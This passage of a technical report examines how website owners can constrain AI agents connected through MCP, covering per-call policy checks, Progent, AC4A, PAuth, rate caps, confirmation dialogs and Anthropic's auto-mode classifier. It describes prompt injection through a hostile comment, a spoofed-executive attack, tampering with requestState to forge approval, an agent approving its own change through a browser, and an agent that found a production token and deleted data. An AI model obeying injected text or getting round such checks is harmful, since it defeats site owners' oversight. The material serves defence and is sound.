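Systems divide permissions differently, even among those built on WordPress. WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large organisations, requires two steps before an agent can access a site. According to its *WordPress MCP*, an administrator of the organisation must turn MCP on, and then an administrator of the organisation or of the particular application must enable the WordPress tools. A separate set of tools handles deployments and environment management, so a company can let an agent edit articles without also letting it deploy code.

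WordPress VIP's *WordPress MCP tools* labels each tool as a read, a write, or a write that is destructive or irreversible. These labels come close to identifying permanent writes but don't separate draft writes from live ones. As with the adapter's default server, the agent runs every site-specific ability through one general tool.

Drupal is open-source software that organisations can run themselves, while Contentful and Sanity are commercial services that store content and deliver it to separately built websites. None of the three is based on WordPress.

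| System | Finest grant | Separate right to publish | Separate environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | Type of content, and own or others' work; finer with custom code | Yes, `publish_posts` | None in the core software; many hosts offer staging copies |
| Drupal | Type of content and kind of action; finer with extra modules | Yes, with the Content Moderation module | The Workspaces module holds a set of changes back from the live site |
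| Contentful | Selected entries, fields and languages, through custom roles | Yes | Yes, several environments in one space |
| Sanity | Any documents that match a query, down to a single one, through custom roles | In effect, because a role can cover drafts only | Yes, separate datasets |

Sanity's query-based grants are the closest fit for correcting one page, because a custom role could cover only the document with the opening hours. WordPress needs a specially written callback to do the same. Contentful can limit a role to one field, so an agent might edit summaries but not the articles themselves. Custom roles in Sanity and Contentful depend on the customer's plan, so a small site may have only the standard ones.

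A separate environment lets the agent try work that could go badly wrong, such as reorganising tags, on a copy first. This protects the live site only if the agent's credential works on the copy alone. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a token that gave it access to production.

The systems also handle edits to published pages differently. In standard WordPress, saving the change makes it live. Contentful and Sanity keep the published version live and store the edit as a pending change until someone publishes it, and Drupal's Content Moderation module can do the same. On these systems, the example site's 5 weekly edits to published pages would be draft writes. Contentful also requires publication for changes to an image's stored description, so an agent without the right to publish could prepare 117 of the site's 120 writes there. The editors would have more work, with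 107 items to publish each week, although they could publish many of them in batches.

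## Checking every call against a policy

A role or a scope allows the same operations whatever the agent's task. Limiting the agent to one line of page 12, the contact page, requires an enforcement point that compares each call with the current task. Only 9 of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how makers of agent products handle risk, controlled which data and tools their agents could use.

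### What an enforcement point can take into account

According to Surapani and colleagues, a decision about a call depends on who delegated the authority for it and where the agent got the text that prompted it.

No single place in the chain has all of this information:

| Enforcement point | What it can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The editor's request, the whole conversation, the tools of every server | The current state of the post, unless it asks |
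| Proxy between the host and its servers | Calls and results for every server behind it | The editor's request, unless the host sends it; any tool that bypasses the proxy |
| MCP server | The token, the tool, the arguments, its own earlier calls, the state of the post | The editor's request; tools on other servers |
| Content system | The account, the operation, the state of the post | The task, and usually the tool |

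An enforcement point can allow a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. Tool annotations can inform this choice. The enforcement point also needs a rule for its own failures. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a service that checks each pair of action and resource before forwarding a call. If the program that evaluates the policy returns no answer or a malformed one, the service refuses the call (failing closed). The agent receives the refusal and can try to finish the task another way.

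### Five levels of narrowing

A policy can reduce an agent's privileges at five levels:

| Level | What the policy narrows | Possible rule on the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model knows about | For image work, list only `set_image_description` and tools that read published posts |
| Invocation | Whether a listed tool may run now | Run `publish_post` only after an editor has approved a revision |
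| Arguments | What a permitted tool may act on, and with what values | Accept `update_page` only for page 12 |
| Returned data | What a tool sends back to the model | Return comments without the commenters' e-mail addresses |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent may do for the main agent | Give the sub-agent that describes images no other writing tool |

The tools visible to an agent can change during a task. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes AgenTRIM as restricting the tools exposed at each step. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) combine this restriction with planning. One model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside text, and each step then gets only the tool it needs. If the plan is to read the comments and then correct page 12, a comment cannot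 add a step that publishes something. But it can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next, so a stranger's phone number could reach page 12 through the planned edit. An MCP server is not allowed to change its tool list as a side effect of other requests, so the host is the natural place to hide tools.

Narrowing the returned data addresses part of that weakness. Del Rosario and colleagues describe using a separate model without privileges to read the untrusted text and return only structured data. On the example site, it could return a page number and the closing time a reader reported. The time could still be wrong, but a field that accepts only times can't contain an instruction or a phone number.

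### One allowed call and one refused

Suppose an editor tells the agent that the office now closes at six, and asks it to check readers' comments for other mistakes in the opening hours and correct the contact page. A policy for this task could look like this, in an invented notation:

```yaml
standing_rules:          # the site's owner writes these once
  - forbid: [update_page, publish_post, set_image_description]
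    when: session.has_read_embargoed_draft

task_rules:              # these apply to this task only
  - allow: read_comments
  - allow: read_page
    when: page_id == 12
  - allow: update_page
    when: page_id == 12 and lines_changed(page_id, content) <= 1

otherwise: refuse
```

The agent reads the page and the comments, then calls `update_page` with a text in which only the closing time differs. The MCP server handles the call in four steps:

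1. It validates the token, the scope and the format of the arguments.
2. It looks for a standing rule that forbids the call. The session has read no embargoed draft, so none applies.
3. It finds the task rule for `update_page`. The call names page 12, and a comparison with the stored text shows one changed line.
4. It passes the call to the content system and adds it to the session's history.

Now suppose that one of the comments tells AI assistants to replace the phone number as well, and the model complies. The new text differs from the stored one in two lines. No rule allows that, so the server refuses the call and replies:

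```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 14,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": true,
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Refused: this task may change one line of page 12. The call changes two."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The reason lets the agent drop the phone number and retry with only the hours. Without it, the agent might repeat the same call or give up.

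The rule about changed lines needs the stored text, so it fits better in the server or the content system than in a check that has only the call. The model could also get around the rule easily by putting the stranger's number on the same line as the hours, and the server would accept the edit. A tool such as `set_opening_hours`, which accepts only days and times, would prevent that, though it could still publish the wrong hours.

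### Hiding tools from the model

Putting the limits in the prompt and trusting the model to follow them is much less work. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared this with a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the model's list. He built a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe and GitHub, labelled each with a domain such as payments or analytics, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside the one domain it has permission for. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer messages an analytics agent, ordering it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model had 71 to 182 tools to choose from in each task, unless the proxy had shortened the list.

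| Model | Forbidden choices, no guidance | Forbidden choices, allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden choices, tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist listed every permitted tool and prohibited all others. Claims of authority, such as the supposed officer's, were the most effective attack on Claude Haiku 4.5. In tasks with such claims, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the allowlist.

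These percentages probably overstate the danger, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool. In a separate test he let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these cases. These requests differed from the adversarial tasks, but the contrast is large. All three models are also small, and larger current ones may do better. The allowlist's uneven effect is more informative. It nearly eliminated forbidden choices for Llama but did little for Qwen, and a site's owner would have had no obvious way to predict that.

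Any model would have scored zero in the last column, because Uppala counts how often a model selects a forbidden tool and the proxy had already removed those tools from the list. The proxy checks each call again when it arrives, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. This guarantee holds for any model, provided the labels are correct, the policy file is sound and nobody has stolen the signing key. The check has a median processing time of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single local machine.

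Hiding forbidden tools doesn't prevent the misuse of permitted ones. With the proxy in place, Llama still called some tool for 71% of the 100 requests it couldn't satisfy. On the example site, the proxy could hide `publish_post` while the agent corrects the contact page, but the agent would add the stranger's phone number with `update_page`, which it needs for the correction.

The effect on useful work was mixed. Llama completed 82.1% of 140 legitimate tasks with hidden tools and 77.9% with the allowlist, while Qwen completed 48.6% and 60.7%, respectively. The proxy refused no authorized calls, so Uppala attributes the differences to the changed choice of tools.

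In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) show the model a risky tool only if the task needs it and a trusted fact, such as a user's confirmation, also authorizes it. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop bad tool arguments or misuse after authorization. The protection also fails if injected text can create the authorizing fact. WordPress.com's `user_confirmed` field wouldn't qualify as a trusted fact, because the agent fills it in.

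### Letting a model write the policy

The example site's owner could write the standing rules in an afternoon, but couldn't write new task rules for every request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the task rules from the user's request and the list of tools. These rules allow or forbid each tool depending on its arguments. Ordinary code then applies the rules to every call, checking prohibitions first and refusing anything that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, by default it sends the agent a message with the reason and the agent's original task.

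The first policy is fairly safe because the model writes it before reading any outside text. But tasks change as the agent learns more. After each call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy may need an update. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

That proposal could come from a hostile comment, so Progent compares it with the old policy. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one refused. Progent makes this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Any expansion needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

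Suppose the editor had asked the agent to correct whichever pages the comments complain about. The first policy couldn't name those pages. After reading the comments, the model might propose adding permission to edit page 30. An honest complaint and a hostile comment would lead to the same proposal. The solver can establish only that the proposal would expand the agent's permissions, so someone still has to judge whether to approve it.

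Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they approved every expansion of the policy automatically to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

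The improvement varies by model. *ATrust* (2026) found that the success rate of attacks on undefended agents in AgentDojo ranged from 8.3% with Kimi-K2.5 to 51.2% with Qwen3-Coder. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. This is a much smaller drop in percentage points than with GPT-4o, but it still prevented more than 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded.

Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a travel agent to pick a different legitimate hotel. The same exclusion applies to a website comment that persuades an agent to publish the wrong closing time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead an update to relax those rules.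 The solver detects the relaxation, but this helps only if someone then refuses it.

### Letting the user or the server decide

In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe a system that lets an agent's call through only if the permissions granted by the user cover everything the call needs. Each permission pairs a resource with an action. The application arranges its resources in a hierarchy and reports which permissions a call needs, and the user creates and removes permissions in a dashboard that the agent can't change. A website could offer "all pages" with "page 12" beneath it, and an editor could grant `write` on page 12 alone. AC4A's usual `write` action includes deletion, so the site should define separate actions for deleting and publishing.

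AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that work through a browser, so it could also cover a dashboard that an editor has left open. The evidence is two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, which don't measure how often AC4A stops attacks or refuses useful calls. Sharma and Grossman also say that access control can ensure that an action is permitted but not that it is correct.

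PAuth tries to close that gap by checking each call against the task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a spending limit. A cap of $500 per payment doesn't mean that an agent may pay $499 when it was told to pay $100. Similarly, a standing rule that lets the agent edit published pages doesn't mean it may edit page 30 when the editor asked for a change to page 12.

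Under PAuth, the user signs the task and every server involved receives its text. Each server uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program, then derives from that program the exact call it should receive. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance and the balance is $1,200, the bank making the payment accepts a transfer of $300 to that card but asks the user about a transfer of $301. The card company signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't invent a different one.

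Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 634 calls that deviated from the user's task. In every case, the server stopped the call and asked the user, who could still approve it. Of 100 legitimate tasks, 71 went through in their original wording without a question. The other 29 triggered one because they left something open, such as which channels a new colleague should join. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to be fully specific, all 100 went through. The false-refusal rate is therefore 29% or zero, depending on whether users write that precisely. For real users it is probably closer to 29%, although an agent could restate a vague request and ask the user to confirm it once.

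PAuth suits payments better than writing. The server can't predict a value that a language model has to generate, so PAuth treats any actual value as a mismatch. All 100 of the example site's weekly image descriptions would trigger a question, as would most of its 17 text edits. The 2 publications and the tag deletion would fit well, because an editor can name the revision or the tag in the request. Each server also has to read the user's request, and its operator has to pay for a translation, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests.

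### Dangerous combinations

An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out can leak a secret through calls that are each harmless on their own. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

People often picture the way out as an e-mail tool or a web request. On a website, publishing is itself external communication, since anyone can read the result. Three ordinary tools on one MCP server are therefore enough to complete the set:

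| Part of the trifecta | Where it occurs on the example site |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Open comments |
| Private data | The 10 embargoed drafts |
| A way to send information out | `publish_post`, `update_page`, `set_image_description` |

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a design rule based on a similar observation. In one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision through a person or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change, including one that leaks no data.

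A session with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. An agent that reads comments and edits the contact page, with no access to drafts, can publish a stranger's phone number. A live website is arguably a sensitive system, in which case this session has all three properties and needs supervision. The rule allows either reading, and an owner who cares about defacement as well as leaks should choose the stricter one.

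The example site can avoid the full trifecta by dividing the agent's work into separate sessions. In one session, the agent can read comments and edit published pages but can't open drafts. In another, it can read and save drafts but has no tool for live writes. All 120 weekly writes remain possible, because image descriptions need only published material and `publish_post` needs only the number of an approved revision. Private text could still leak slowly if the agent copied a sentence from an embargoed draft into another draft and an editor published it without noticing.

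An alternative is to track what each session has read. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggests that once a session is tainted, any action that could send data out should be blocked or require explicit human approval. The standing rule in the policy above is stricter because it forbids live writes after the session has read an embargoed draft, whether or not it has also read comments. Tracking sessions interrupts fewer tasks than splitting them but is harder to check.

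Both methods can fail if information travels by another route. The website's MCP server can't detect whether the editor's host has also connected an e-mail account, so only the host, or a proxy in front of every server, can apply the rule to all of them. A host that keeps notes between sessions may carry private text from one to another. Two agents can also have everything the attack requires between them, for example if one reads comments and embargoed drafts and sends summaries to another that can publish. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of an organisation's agents combine.

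### Caps on total change

A series of permitted edits can ruin a site even if each one would pass on its own. An agent with general permission to edit published posts could change all 400 of them in under seven minutes at one call per second. The cause might be an attack, or simply a misread instruction in a loop. Surapani and colleagues count limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. For a small website, though, simple counters go a long way:

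| Tool | Usual week | Cap in any seven days |
|---|---|---|
| `set_image_description` | 100 | 150 |
| `save_draft` | 12 | 30 |
| `update_page` | 5 | 10 |
| `publish_post` | 2 | 4 |
| `delete_tag` | 1 | 1 |

With these caps, a faulty agent could damage at most 10 published pages through `update_page` before it had to wait. The window should move continuously, because if the counter reset every Monday at midnight, the agent could make 10 edits just before the reset and 10 just after.

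A cap on the total number of changes limits the damage, but the agent could still use up its 150 image descriptions in a few minutes. If the server also allowed no more than 30 an hour, writing all 150 would take about five hours, and an editor might notice the first bad descriptions in time to stop the rest. MCP already requires servers to limit the rate of calls, but a limit meant to prevent overload may be thousands of calls an hour, which is far too high to protect the content.

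The server has to keep one count for the whole site. The agent could reset a per-session counter by opening a new session, and with per-token counters, three editors' agents could together make 30 edits a week. The server must also check and increase the counter in a single operation, or several calls arriving together could all pass before any of them is counted.

Counting calls also doesn't measure how much each call changes. One permitted call to `update_page` can delete all the text on a page, so the policy could refuse any edit that removes more than, say, a fifth of the text. This would occasionally block a legitimate rewrite. For tag deletion, the number of posts that have the tag is a better measure than the number of tags deleted.

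Caps work poorly against slow damage. At 10 edits a week, an agent could alter all 400 posts in 40 weeks without reaching the limit, so someone has to review the changes in the meantime. Caps also hinder unusual but legitimate work, such as describing 300 images after a redesign. The owner can raise the cap for that week or grant a one-off privilege budget that the agent uses up as it works. The agent must have no tool that can change the cap or the budget.

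## Asking a person to confirm a change

Some edits require a person's judgment rather than a rule. If an agent proposes a new closing time for the contact page, the server can count the changed lines, but only the editor knows whether the office closes at six. An enforcement point can hold the agent's tool call until the editor answers. How much this protects the site depends on which part of the system requires the answer.

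### Who enforces the question

The weakest safeguard is an instruction telling the agent to ask for confirmation in the chat. This catches some mistakes, since an editor who wants one tag deleted can refuse when the agent proposes to delete five. But the request reflects only the agent's understanding of the change, which may be wrong. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy, so a truthful request would have sounded harmless. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile comment may also follow one to make the change without asking.

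A dialog from the host is stronger, because the host's code displays it before sending the call, whatever the model generates. But the server can't tell whether the host showed a dialog, and another host might send the same call without one. Users also turn dialogs off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

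The third option is for the server to refuse the write until it has proof that a person approved it. This works with every host and blocks unapproved writes even when the model makes a mistake or follows injected instructions, provided the model can't produce the proof itself.

| Who enforces it | If the model never asks | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The write goes through | A mistake the model doesn't notice; injected text |
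| The host | The dialog still appears | "Always allow" settings; another host; careless approval |
| The server | The server refuses the write | Proof that the agent can supply; careless approval |

WordPress.com's documented confirmations mostly belong in the first row, because the agent fills in `user_confirmed` itself. For changes to the site's settings and the user's profile, the tool descriptions that Scalekit reproduces include an instruction for the model to ask the user, but don't mention such a field.

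The server comes closer to enforcing confirmation for three operations: changing a collaborator's role, removing a collaborator and uninstalling a plug-in. If the agent calls one of them without `user_confirmed`, the server returns a preview. A second call with the field set to `true` applies the change. The preview helps prevent unintended changes because the server generates it. But nothing in the descriptions ties the second call to the first, so a model could presumably send `true` on its first call.

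The preview procedure doesn't cover inviting a new collaborator, although an invitation can grant the Administrator role. The descriptions just instruct the model not to send one unless the site's owner has asked for it. A stranger who wanted an account would try to trigger an invitation through a comment.

The host can add its own dialog. According to Scalekit's *WordPress MCP server for AI agents*, a newer WordPress.com interface reports each operation's approval requirements. A host could use those requirements to decide when to show its dialog. This would move WordPress.com's confirmations into the second row of the table, but it is unclear whether any host does this.

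### A two-step write

To enforce approval, a server can separate proposing a change from making it. On the example site, a correction to the opening hours could go like this:

1. The agent calls `propose_page_update` with the new text of page 12. The server leaves the page alone. It stores the proposed text, the page's current revision number (say, 88), the user's identity from the access token, and an expiry time ten minutes away.
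2. The server compares the proposal with the page and returns a preview. It also returns a handle, a random identifier for the stored change.
3. The editor opens an approval page on the site, logs in, reads the comparison and approves that change.
4. The server checks that the change is approved, unexpired and unused, and that page 12 is still at revision 88. If so, it saves the stored text.

The agent can't change the wording after approval, because the server saves its own copy of the proposal. The revision check keeps an approved change from overwriting other people's edits. Suppose a colleague adds a holiday notice to page 12 at 10:03 and the editor approves the new hours at 10:05. The proposal contains the whole page as it stood at 10:00, so saving it would erase the notice. The server rejects the save, and the agent has to propose the change again using the updated page.

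Checking that a page hasn't changed and saving the update have to be a single operation, or another edit could arrive between them. WordPress.com's tools return the date a page was last modified, so an agent can compare dates before it saves. But the *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* lists no way for the agent to specify which version its update was based on, so an edit made between the comparison and the save could still be missed.

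The handle that identifies a change may end up in a log or a shared conversation, where a freelancer without publishing rights could find it. Model Context Protocol guidance therefore advises servers to store each change under both its handle and the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and to reject the handle if anyone else presents it.

The handle has to expire because the reasons for an approval can change. An editor might approve a publication and then learn that the embargo runs for another week. Without an expiry, the agent could still publish if it hadn't yet used the approval. The handle should also work only once. Otherwise, after an editor had published a post and withdrawn it, the agent could publish it again with the old approval. The revision check might not prevent this, since withdrawing a post doesn't necessarily change its text.

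### Whether the model can approve its own change

MemberPress, a WordPress plug-in for selling memberships, has a two-step procedure for destructive operations. The first call returns a preview and a single-use token, and the second must include the token. The plug-in's server enforces this, so no client can skip the first step. But the token goes back to the caller, normally the agent, which can make both calls without consulting anyone. The caller always receives the preview before the operation runs, which may be enough to correct a mistake, but the procedure doesn't establish that a person approved the change.

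For that, the approval has to arrive by a route the model can't use. The approval page in the example above meets this condition if only the editor can log in to it. But if the editor's host also has a browser tool and the editor is already logged in, the agent could open the page and click "Approve". The site can prevent this by asking for a passkey that needs the editor's fingerprint, or by sending the request to the editor's phone. This extra step would be too much for a hundred changes a week, but is probably acceptable for a handful.

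### Elicitation in the July revision

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a standard way for an MCP server to ask the user a question during a call. Before the July revision, the server could send its question while the original call stayed open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server now ends the call with a request for more input. The client collects the answer and resends the whole call with the answer attached.

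For the contact page, the server's first reply could be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approve_edit": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Change closing time on the public contact page from 17:00 to 18:00?",
          "requestedSchema": {
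            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "approved": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
            },
            "required": ["approved"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

The editor can accept, decline, or cancel by closing the form. The server should save the page only if the action is `accept` and `approved` is true, because the editor could submit the form with the box unticked. Clients that support default values should pre-fill the form with them, so a default of `true` would tick the box for the editor.

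The `requestState` string lets the server resume the operation without storing anything. The client must return it unchanged, but a malicious client might not. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that asks whether to delete three files and records "step 1" in the string. The client returns "step 2" and a different file, and the server treats the deletion as already confirmed by the user and deletes that file.

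To prevent this, the protocol requires servers to protect the string cryptographically against tampering whenever it influences authorization or access. The server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's arguments in the string. The digest is a short code that changes if the arguments do, so the agent can't get approval for a new closing time and then use it to change the phone number. These measures don't prevent an approval from being reused before it expires, so a server that needs single-use approvals has to keep its own record of the ones it has accepted.

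In form mode, the server asks the host to show the user a dialog, but it can't verify that a person answered. *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, in the Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Ruby SDK, shows client code that builds the answers with a function and repeats the call. The server can't distinguish those answers from ones an editor entered. The protocol requires clients to let users review their answers before sending them, so the model can't fill in the form on its own if the host complies.

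URL mode gives stronger evidence that a person confirmed the change. The server sends a web address. The client shows the full address, asks for consent, and opens the page where neither the client nor the model can read it. URL mode is mainly used for passwords, payments and logins to other services, but it can also be used for an approval page.

In this mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the address. A server that treated it as approval would save the edit before the editor had seen the comparison, so the server has to check its own record of what happened on the page. The July revision removed the notification that told the client when the user had finished, so the client now repeats the original call to check whether the user is done, according to Model Context Protocol.

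The server must also verify that the person who opens the address is the one whose agent made the call. Without this check, a freelancer could trigger an approval request and send the link to an editor, who might approve it as their own. The check makes elicitation unsuitable for review by a second person, so a site where editors approve freelancers' changes needs a review queue in the content system.

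Servers must not send an elicitation request to a client that hasn't declared support for it. Körbächer advises refusing a destructive operation cleanly in that case, since the alternatives are a call that hangs or a write that nobody confirmed. He also points out that nothing in the protocol stops a server from asking forever, so developers should cap the number of rounds. An editor who has declined the same change five times may accept the sixth request to get rid of it.

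### What the editor needs to see

A dialog that reads "Allow `update_page`?" gives the editor nothing to judge. Suppose the agent has followed the hostile comment and added the stranger's phone number to its correction. A more useful prompt would look like this:

```text
Edit the contact page (page 12)

Status   Public. The change appears at once.
Items    1 page, 2 lines

Before   Open Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 17:00
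After    Open Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 18:00

Before   Phone: 555 0100
After    Phone: 555 0199

Undo     An editor can restore the earlier version.
```

The editor asked about opening hours, so the second change stands out. The model's summary might have mentioned only the hours. The server should therefore generate the comparison from the stored page and the proposed text, not from the agent's description.

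The server can also check whether the page is public. WordPress VIP instead advises the agent to fetch a post before updating it, because publication takes effect immediately. The number of items matters most for deletions. Before deleting a tag on WordPress.com, the agent is supposed to fetch the tag's name and how many posts use it. A person can question "Delete the tag 'events' from 40 posts" more easily than "Delete tag 17".

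The confirmation prompt must state correctly whether the change can be undone. According to the WordPress.com tools reference, deleted media goes to the trash, but *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents* describes the deletion as permanent. A model that read only the first document would tell the editor that the deletion can be undone, which may be wrong. The server's developer should find out what the system does and put the answer in the prompt.

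A form can show only a single text message and fields for simple values, so a comparison of two long articles fits better on a web page opened through URL mode. Even a good comparison doesn't show where the agent got the new phone number. The host could add that the agent had read 14 public comments before making the tool call, which might make the editor check the change more carefully.

### What a 93% approval rate means

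Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and gives this as a reason for offering an automatic check. Anthropic's August 2026 post puts the rate at 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts behind its figure, so the difference may reflect different users or settings as much as a change in habits.

Both careful and careless reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer approves 97, and so does someone who rejects three at random. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. The approval rate does show how rarely a prompt changes the outcome, which is about once in 14 prompts at 93% and once in 33 at 97%.

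Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people read some requests more closely than others. However, a user may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, which is a less likely reason for rejecting a single command.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in the August post. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

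The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for an editor guarding a real website. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic was also defending a decision to reduce the number of prompts. Still, the study's figures would have to be very far off for prompts to be a dependable barrier. Cyera estimated that human confirmation would have prevented most of its 344 cases, but that assumed people much more attentive than these testers.

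### Replacing the person with a classifier

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this review. Other actions, including calls to outside tools, go to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a call, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

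Anthropic's first post gives these error rates for the complete classifier:

| Test set | Size | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real calls | 10,000 | Harmless call blocked | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | Dangerous call allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous call allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary mistakes, but it rests on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because file edits skip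 the check.

In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. However, anyone could recognise the dangerous commands in this study without knowing the project. An editor can catch mistakes that require knowledge the classifier lacks, such as wrong opening hours.

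Another of Anthropic's results is only weak evidence for auto mode. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent.

On the example site, the classifier would have trouble detecting the stranger's phone number as a problem, because it would never see the comment that supplied it. If the editor had asked the agent to read the comments and fix whatever was out of date, a new number on the contact page would look like part of the job. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

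Site owners may soon be unable to rely on the host's confirmation dialog. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An editor who connects a website through one of these apps might then see no dialog before an ordinary edit. A confirmation that the website's server enforces doesn't depend on that setting.

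### From 120 prompts a week to 8

Asking the example site's editors to confirm every write would produce 120 prompts a week. Asking only about live or permanent writes would produce 108, including 100 for new image descriptions, which appear in public at once. The site exempts those descriptions, which have a length limit and a weekly cap, and an editor can look through a sample of them afterwards. That leaves 8 prompts a week, for 5 edits to published pages, 2 publications and 1 tag deletion.

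A simple formula gives the expected number of errors that pass a confirmation:

```text
missed errors = N × e × (1 − c)

N = number of prompts
e = share of the proposed writes that contain an error
c = average share of those errors that the editor notices
```

If attention falls with the number of prompts, *c* depends on *N*. The inputs below are assumptions, and none of them comes from a website:

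- 2% of all writes contain an error.
- The editor notices 17% of errors in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. These rates come from Anthropic's testers, but the sudden drop at 50 is a simplification.
- The editor answers a whole week's prompts in one sitting, with the 8 important ones spread evenly among the rest.

With 120 prompts, *c* is (50 × 17% + 70 × 5%) / 120, or 10%. With 8 prompts, it is 17%.

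| | Confirm all 120 | Confirm 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a year | 6,240 | 416 |
| Errors missed a year in the 8 important weekly writes | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Errors missed a year in the other 112 weekly writes | 105 | 116 |

On these assumptions, asking less often prevents less than one important error a year and lets through about 12 more minor ones. If the editor answered 24 prompts a day instead of 120 in one sitting, their attention would never drop, and asking less often would no longer prevent any important errors. The main reason to ask less often is to save time. At 20 seconds each, 120 prompts take 40 minutes a week, and 8 take less than three.

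The editor could spend some of the saved time on the remaining prompts. If a full minute on each and a clear before-and-after comparison raised the share of errors noticed to 50%, which is another assumption, the number of important errors missed would fall from 6.9 to 4.2 a year. That is a larger gain than cutting the number of prompts gives, and it would take eight minutes a week. Someone would still have to find and reverse the errors that were missed.

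## Undoing an agent's changes

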